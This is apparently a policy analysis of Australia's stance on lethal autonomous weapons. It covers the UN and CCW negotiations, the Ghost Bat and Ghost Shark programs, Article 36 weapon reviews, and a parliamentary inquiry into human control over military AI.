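Australia also supports voluntary measures, including the political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy that the United States launched in 2023. Officials, allies and journalists can use a declaration to judge a government's conduct, so Human Rights Watch went too far when it dismissed such measures as providing "no restraint". The 2023 declaration also applies to military AI in general, including systems such as Lavender that a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover. But a declaration does not prohibit any weapon, and a government that ignores it breaks no law. It can supplement a treaty, and Australia has not explained why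 it should replace one.

### Did Australia narrow the 2024 resolution?

The second resolution set up talks in New York in 2025, open to all states, including those outside the CCW. The First Committee adopted it on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, as Stop Killer Robots reported in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Australia voted in favour. The coalition had hoped for a more ambitious resolution, and SafeGround wrote in its 2025 primer that certain states, "including Australia", had limited its ambition by seeking to reduce its scope.

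SafeGround gives no evidence for this claim, such as an earlier draft, a proposed amendment or a statement by a diplomat. But the circumstantial evidence is fairly good. Australia had said a year earlier that it opposed parallel processes, and the sponsors specified that the New York talks would support the Group's mandate.

Australia praised this wording when the talks opened on 12 May 2025. Speaking for 21 states, its representative said that a process outside the Group "would take us backwards rather than forwards", according to the Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). He added that many of the 21 had made the same argument in their submissions to the Secretary-General's 2024 report. They included Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

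Australia wanted a narrow resolution and was pleased with the one it got. But by the following May at least 20 other states were on the same side, several with more diplomatic influence. SafeGround is plausibly right about what Australia wanted, but its account of who changed the text is unproven.

### The rolling text

The Group's main product since 2024 has been a document that diplomats call the rolling text. At the end of 2023 the CCW's parties asked the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so states could work out what the rules should be without first settling whether they would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a draft and revised it from session to session as delegations argued over it.

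The text is divided into sections, which delegates call boxes, each on a different element of a possible instrument. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without a person intervening. All agreement was provisional until the whole text was settled. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, described the finished text as a non-binding document that could lead to negotiations.

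The draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", whereas the campaign uses "meaningful human control". In September 2025, delegations disputed what the draft's phrase meant, according to *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the UN. Meaningful control also depends on context, but "context-appropriate" gives armed forces more room to decide how much control a situation needs.

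At the end of that session, Brazil read a statement for 42 states. They called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations and said they were ready to begin them within the CCW. Moyes (2025) pointed out in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that 14 of the 42 were NATO members, including France and Germany. France and Germany had both joined Australia's statement in New York only four months before. In November the group, which had grown to 44 states, submitted its position as a working paper to the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties (2025).

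Australia did not join the 44 states that asked for negotiations on "an instrument", which is hard to reconcile with its stated reasons. Those states had accepted Australia's condition about the forum and did not insist that the instrument be binding. Moyes made a similar complaint about Britain, which had repeatedly called the CCW its preferred forum but then did not support negotiating there. Australia could still argue that the text was unfinished, but the 44 states had conceded this and wanted to finish it by negotiating.

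### Wong's statement and the votes of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Foreign Minister Penny Wong told the UN Security Council that decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines. Her statement closely resembles SafeGround's argument from human dignity.

The similarity matters less than it seems because the rule's effect depends on what counts as delegating. If launching the weapon already counts as the human decision, few of the weapons that worry the campaign would break Wong's rule. The idea was also not new to the government. SBS had reported in 2020 that the defence force had a policy that machines alone would never decide to kill. Campaigners can still use the statement to ask the government which weapons it rules out, and why a rule containing the word "never" should not be law.

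Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that the First Committee's 2025 resolution called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. Twenty-one states, including New Zealand but not Australia, submitted the draft resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025).

On 6 November Australia was one of 156 states that voted in favour. It insisted, however, that any negotiations stay in the CCW and not prejudge their outcome. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists no separate Australian explanation, only a joint one that Britain delivered for a group of states.

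| Year | First Committee vote (for, against, abstaining) | Australia's vote | What Australia said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | In favour | The CCW is the right forum, and it is too early to negotiate a binding instrument |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | In favour | The New York talks should support the Geneva group (said in May 2025, when they opened) |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | In favour | Negotiations should stay in the CCW and not prejudge their outcome |
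| 2026 | 163 in favour | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The figure for 2026 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The total does not show how Australia voted, although a vote in favour would fit its record. The full Assembly votes again on what the committee adopts. Podar's *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (2024) reports that support there rose from 152 states in 2023 to 166 in 2024. In 2025, 164 states voted in favour, 6 voted against and 7 abstained.

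These votes are weak evidence of support for a treaty. The first two resolutions asked for a report and talks, and the third left negotiations to a body where any state could object. Australia could vote for all three without changing its position, as the United States could when it voted in 2023. SafeGround is therefore right to judge the government more by its explanations than by its votes.

### From 44 states to 76

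Support for negotiating on the basis of the rolling text grew quickly in 2026. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the international coalition's monitoring project, Automated Decision Research, counts 46 supporting states at the end of 2025. Another 26 declared their support at the Group's March session, partly through a statement by its African members, and four more had done so by 4 September, making 76. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. It is unconfirmed whether Australia is among the 76. It is absent from the 2025 paper, but the total also includes states that declared their support individually.

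Australia took an active part in the March session, where 49 countries spoke for themselves or for a group. Five of them (Russia, Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil) spoke ten times or more. Australia came next, at the top of the group that spoke five to nine times. The count measures how active countries were but not what they wanted, since Russia and Austria spoke the most and had opposite aims.

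The Group finished its work in early September, and all 128 parties accepted the result, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The final report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch welcomed these points in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) but said Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text.

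The restriction adds less than it might appear to, because the Group had already agreed in 2023 that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, as Japan's delegate noted in the First Committee that year. The restriction is also much narrower than the campaign's proposed ban on weapons that target people. The statement about human control is more valuable. Russia had argued in 2023 that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators and that existing law did not need adapting, but it did not block a text that makes human control a condition of obeying that law.

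SafeGround wrote in 2025 that "no decisive progress can be made in the CCW". The September agreement was more progress than SafeGround had expected, but whether it was decisive depended on what the parties did with it in November.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. The Group's mandate was ending, so the parties had to decide whether and how to continue its work. Secretary-General António Guterres urged them in a video message to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026) reported in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Midway through the conference, the international coalition counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument.

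The parties agreed to spend two more years elaborating an instrument, which takes the talks to 2028, but could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Ziegler (2026) called the outcome a minimal consensus in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and said the agreement did not settle whether future measures would be binding. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also named Israel as an opponent.

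This outcome is close to what Australia had been asking for. The work stays in the CCW and moves towards an instrument whose legal form is still open. It falls well short of SafeGround's request that Australia support a binding treaty in "an inclusive forum", meaning one where a few states could not block the rest.

The best argument for Australia's approach is that the CCW keeps the major military powers in the negotiations, including several that never joined the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. If Russia and the United States refused to join a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind two of the states most able to build them. The September text also shows that negotiating by consensus can produce results. A description of these weapons that Russia and the United States accept is more useful for restraining them than a stricter one that both reject.

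The drawback of the CCW is that it works by consensus, so any member state can block a treaty. Russia told the First Committee in 2023 that it opposed any binding instrument on autonomous weapons, whatever the forum. As long as Russia holds that view, the CCW can produce guidance but not a treaty. Australia's position allows for a binding instrument later, but Australia has not said what would make the time right or what it would do if Russia never agreed.

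If negotiations moved outside the CCW, negotiators could take the rolling text from Geneva with them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025) recommended that states wanting an instrument build on that text in whatever forum they choose. This weakens Australia's claim that an outside process would set the work back. It also makes two more years in Geneva easier to defend, since a better text would be useful in either place. The case for staying would be much harder to make if the mandate ran out in 2028 with the same states still objecting.

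## Ghost Bat, Ghost Shark and limits on military autonomy, 2017 to 2026

While Australian diplomats were calling a treaty premature, the Department of Defence was paying for research on autonomous machines, and later began buying them. In 2017 it launched Trusted Autonomous Systems, a research centre shared with companies and universities, with A$50 million for the first seven years. Its core partners were BAE Systems Australia, the Australian arms maker DefendTex, and RMIT University, where Byrne teaches.

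Caldwell liked some of the centre's work, including a project developing software to advise operators, in near-real time, on the law and ethics of a fire support mission. She called such aids to human decisions a positive step. She was most worried by a A$9 million project on the ethics and law of autonomous systems, run from the University of Queensland and UNSW Canberra, which she saw as an attempt to program ethics into weapons. She was concerned that the research gave the government a reason to keep its options open, even though a weapon programmed not to attack some unlawful targets is presumably better than one without any such limits.

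### The 2020 survey

Caldwell's report also surveyed four sectors, mostly from websites, budget papers and public hearings.

| Sector | What Caldwell found | What she asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | A policy that a human will always take part in lethal decisions, with no stated degree of control | A commitment never to develop or use fully autonomous weapons |
| Arms makers | No policy on such weapons at Boeing, DefendTex or Lockheed Martin; public statements in favour of human control at BAE and Thales, but nothing binding | A refusal to develop or supply them |
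| Universities | No easily identifiable limit on the weapons use of research at any Australian university | Clear policies, and public support for a ban |
| Technology firms | No safeguards in Australia, though Google's staff had pushed it out of Project Maven, a Pentagon image-analysis contract | Company policies, or contracts with Defence that forbid this use |

The survey is more useful as a list of missing policies than as evidence of what weapons were being developed. Caldwell's conclusion that Defence was in some cases working on "explicitly fully autonomous weapons" goes beyond her own examples. By her account, people still largely controlled DefendTex's Drone 40, a loitering munition. She was unsure how much control an operator kept over the Polish loitering munition Warmate after switching on its attack function.

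She found that most of the partner universities had agreed to give Defence exclusive rights to the technology they developed, which deserves more attention than she gave it. If she is right, a university that later adopted an ethics policy would have little say over work it had already handed over.

When senators asked Defence for a firmer position in October 2019, General Angus Campbell, the chief of the defence force, told them there was "no one answer" to where the human is in the system. His answer set no minimum level of human control, though it is reasonable as a description, because a missile defence gun and a patrol aircraft need different arrangements.

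### Ghost Bat

Ghost Bat is an uncrewed jet about 12 metres long that Boeing developed with the Royal Australian Air Force to fly alongside crewed fighters. The Australian government contributed A$40 million to the early project, originally called Loyal Wingman. *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) reports that Australia has since contracted for 18 aircraft. Eight are test aircraft, nine are of a second version, and one is the first of a larger combat version with internal weapons bays.

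Ghost Bat has released two kinds of weapon. It fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Woomera range in South Australia, in a test announced in about December 2025. On 1 December 2026 Boeing announced the aircraft's first air-to-ground release, of an inert GBU-39 Small Diameter Bomb at Point Mugu in California (D'Urso, 2026, *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Releases GBU-39 Small Diameter Bomb for the First Time*). Boeing has not disclosed the date of that test or the type of target.

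The test shows why it is useful to distinguish autonomous flight from autonomous attack. The aircraft flew itself to a suitable release point, manoeuvring to limit its exposure to simulated threats. A Boeing operator at a ground station then authorised the attack, and the aircraft released the bomb and later landed itself.

RAND Australia, a research organisation, told the parliamentary inquiry into Defence's 2022–23 annual report that the Army distinguishes four levels of autonomy. A person may operate the machine remotely, remain in its decision loop, supervise it, or start it and leave it to act. One machine can work at different levels for different tasks. At Point Mugu, navigation was close to the most autonomous level, but releasing the weapon required a person.

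Boeing did not explain in its account who found and chose the target. "Authorised" could mean that an operator picked the target and sent the aircraft to strike it, or that the operator approved a target the aircraft had picked, which would be far less control. The aircraft had an infrared search sensor in its nose, so it had some means of finding targets. But there is no public evidence that a Ghost Bat has selected and attacked a target without a person involved.

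### Ghost Shark

Ghost Shark is a large uncrewed submarine that Anduril, an American defence company, builds in Sydney. In September 2025, Defence Ministers' *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025) announced a A$1.7 billion contract for a fleet. According to RNZ (2025), Pat Conroy, the minister for defence industry, said the fleet would include dozens of submarines, for surveillance and for strikes at very long range, and that the first would enter service at the beginning of 2026. Conroy said in a speech, Defence Ministers' *Anduril Sydney Production Facility Opening* (2025), that Anduril had delivered three prototypes on budget in under three years.

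For a long time the government was vague about what the submarine would carry. The Australian Human Rights Commission's submission *Inquiry into the Department of Defence Annual Report 2022–23* (2024) said it was unclear whether the promised "underwater effects" meant attacks or deliveries. On 19 October 2026, ministers listed payloads for both purposes, including supply caches, sea mines and uncrewed aerial vehicles, in a release reproduced in Luck's *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026). Conroy added that production submarines were reaching the navy at an increasing rate.

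The ministers' phrase "uncrewed aerial vehicles" covers both surveillance and attack drones. Arthur (2026), in *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads*, was more specific and identified a swarm of Altius-600 loitering munitions. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time*, described a video of the submarine releasing drones from its 12-tube launcher. However, there is no public evidence that a Ghost Shark has struck anything, with or without a person's approval.

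Self-navigation matters more for Ghost Shark than for Ghost Bat because radio signals travel poorly through seawater, so nobody can continuously supervise a deeply submerged vehicle. Officials say Ghost Shark would work alongside the crewed submarine fleet, according to CNA's *Australia's new 'Ghost Shark' submarines to carry aerial drones, sea mines* (2026). For a strike, it would have to come up to communicate, or someone would have to make the decision before it left.

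The sea mines may be the most autonomous weapons on board. The ministers did not identify the type, but many modern sea mines lie on the seabed and explode when their sensors detect the magnetic field or noise of a passing ship. No person chooses the ship or the moment, so such a mine arguably meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, although navies have used them for decades. The Mine Ban Treaty doesn't apply, because it covers only anti-personnel mines. Under the campaign's proposed treaty, a mine that targets ships could remain legal if the navy could limit where and for how long it stayed active.

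### Byrne's critique

Byrne (2026) complains mainly that Australia has not said what it would refuse to build. The news site Declassified Australia published the article, *Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare*, on 3 February 2026, and TRANSCEND Media Service reposted it six days later.

Software for finding and attacking targets alarms her most. Her example is Athena AI, a company founded in Australia and bought in 2025 by an American firm now called Sightline Intelligence. She says publicity for the Warfighter, an armed ground vehicle from the Australian company Cyborg Dynamics, describes it as using Athena's software. She also names C2 Robotics, DefendTex and Skyborne Technologies, and says these companies are advancing autonomy "with no regulatory limits".

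That claim is too strong, because the laws of war bind the Australian forces that would use these products, and Defence must review any weapon it acquires. But Australia has no specific rule about autonomy. Targeting software such as Lavender also isn't an autonomous weapon if a person must act on its output before anything fires, and Byrne does not explain whether the Warfighter works that way.

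Her second theme is dependence on the United States. Anduril and Boeing are American, and the second pillar of AUKUS promotes sharing advanced technology among its three members. Later events support her description of the programs as intertwined. In May 2026 the AUKUS defence ministers chose payloads for uncrewed undersea vehicles as their first "signature project" under that pillar. Ministers said some of Australia's new payloads would take part in an exercise at San Diego in October. Boeing tested Ghost Bat's bomb at an American naval range.

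It is harder to show that this dependence explains Australia's policy. The government called a ban premature in 2018, three years before AUKUS existed, so AUKUS didn't create the policy, though it may make it harder to change. Technology also moves in both directions, since the US Navy has expressed interest in Ghost Bat.

One of Byrne's supporting claims needs correction and another needs proof. She says the Ghost Bat plant in Queensland is Boeing's first manufacturing facility outside the United States, but SafeGround's own report quotes Boeing listing advanced manufacturing among its Australian activities in 2020. She also calls Anduril complicit in war crimes, including in Sudan, through its partnership with an arms company in the United Arab Emirates, but she names no weapon, shipment or date.

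Neither error affects her main point. Defence does set some limit, with a policy that a human will always be involved in lethal decisions. But the policy rules out very little because it doesn't say how much involvement is enough.

### How Defence checks a weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". In Australia, weapons law specialists in Defence's Directorate of Operations and Security Law carry out this Article 36 review, in one stage or several. The Australian Human Rights Commission describes what they typically consider:

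1. whether the item is a weapon at all;
2. how forces would normally use it;
3. its technical details;
4. whether it complies with the legal principles that the International Court of Justice set out in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons.

Defence told the inquiry that it reviews new and "materially modified" weapons before acquisition and before operational use, to ensure they can be used lawfully. A weapon can pass this review and still be unlawful in some circumstances. A gun that fires automatically at fast-moving objects, for example, might be lawful against missiles over open sea but unlawful beside a civilian airport. So other controls have to keep the weapon within its lawful uses.

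Defence relies on its "System of Control", which it described to the inquiry as layers of governance, policies and procedures that manage risk at the technical and operational levels. It said the system applies to all technologies, including autonomous weapons. Under it, people exercise control throughout a weapon's life, including at the moment of attack. According to the Commission, Australia has resisted measures that would require a human to make the "trigger-pull" decision.

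Byrne says the framework does not address human control in the design and use of weapons. This seems unfair to the framework's purpose, since layered procedures are a way for people to control what a weapon does. But Defence has not publicly stated how much control people must still have when a weapon fires. The Commission was more precise, accepting that controls should apply throughout a weapon's life and arguing that many of them must apply while it is operating.

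The Commission also found weaknesses in the legal reviews. Nobody can force a state to conduct one, and states need not publish the results. A weapon that keeps learning after its review may no longer behave as the reviewers expected. Defence's promise to review material modifications could address this if retraining on new data counts as a modification. Defence would also need to decide how much retraining would trigger a new review.

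The government has done some work on these problems, convening expert meetings on the legal review of autonomous weapons in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025 (*Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). At the Geneva meeting, officials from several governments presented their national practices. Sharing practices may improve reviews, but it is voluntary, and outsiders still can't check whether Australia reviewed a particular weapon well.

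The ethics tools are weaker still, since a checklist can prompt a designer to think about a risk but doesn't forbid anything. Defence held a three-day workshop on ethical AI in 2019 and planned a chapter of military doctrine on the subject for late 2020. It later told the inquiry that it was developing a responsible AI policy that drew on Australian, British and American ones. Byrne wrote in February 2026 that Defence had still not formally adopted the ethical AI checklist created for it.

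### If every weapon must be lawful

SafeGround has used the government's legal assurances to argue for ruling out fully autonomous weapons. Peter Tesch, a deputy secretary of Defence, told the Senate in 2019 that "all ADF weapons are and will be compliant with our legal obligations". Caldwell replied that fully autonomous weapons cannot comply with those obligations, so Australia would never deploy one, and that it was contradictory not to rule them out.

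The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the government rejects the premise that these weapons cannot be lawful. In a 2020 concept paper, the defence force argued that autonomous systems may one day comply with humanitarian law, and that they would then be preferable to human operators. The government does not contradict itself by promising to use only lawful weapons while expecting some autonomous weapons to be lawful.

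A narrower version of the argument works better. The campaign's treaty design would prohibit systems that nobody can limit or predict. Australia has already said that such systems have no military use, so it would lose little by ruling them out. The government could reply that its reviews already rule them out, but a review binds only Australia and usually stays secret. With a public rule, manufacturers, soldiers and other countries would know where the limit is.

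This argument does not apply to the ban on weapons that target people. That ban is based mainly on dignity, so SafeGround would object to such a weapon even if it passed an Article 36 review.

### The parliamentary inquiry

The inquiry gave the Human Rights Commission a chance to ask for something more definite. In February 2024 it made four recommendations:

- an "informed human in the loop" whenever Australian forces use autonomous weapons;
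- national policy and regulation on developing, testing and using lethal ones;
- an Australian definition of these weapons, without waiting for international agreement;
- a transparent process for Defence to take outside advice on human rights and humanitarian law.

The word "informed" addresses automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment. The Commission quoted an Army strategy's statement that the "slowest element in decision-making is becoming the human decision-maker", and took it as a sign that the Army was too willing to remove people. The statement doesn't express that willingness, but it shows the pressure any approval step will face in a fast-moving battle.

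Read strictly, the first recommendation is tougher than SafeGround's current position, which would let a crew supervise a missile-defence gun without approving each shot. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence think tank, also allowed for supervision, recommending that people stay "in" or "on" the loop for lethal systems. A supporter of military AI and one of its main critics therefore agreed that people should keep some control over lethal force, but differed over how much.

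Some witnesses who thought existing law was adequate still criticised Defence. The University of Queensland group where Liivoja is research lead called Defence's AI policy "confused and convoluted" and wanted more public consultation and more transparency about who is responsible for the policy. Lauren Sanders, who appeared in a private capacity, said each piece of software in the targeting process needs independent assurance before commanders rely on it.

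According to the Parliament of Australia chapter, the subcommittee found Article 36 and the rest of humanitarian law adequate. It urged Defence to keep up its legal reviews, develop ways to test these systems, design them to reduce automation bias and train people to understand their limits. These requests are sensible, but the subcommittee adopted none of the Commission's four recommendations and did not answer the objection that nobody outside Defence can tell whether the reviews are any good.

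Defence may find it harder to dismiss RAND's warning that soldiers serving beside an autonomous weapon could suffer moral injury, meaning lasting distress over a wrong they took part in, if the weapon attacked an illegitimate target. SafeGround cites a survey of Australian Defence Force Academy cadets whose willingness to deploy fell as human control decreased, but it does not give the number of cadets or the size of the fall. Cadets who are reluctant to serve beside such a weapon also do not necessarily support a treaty. Still, they are future officers, and Defence will need them to trust the systems it buys.
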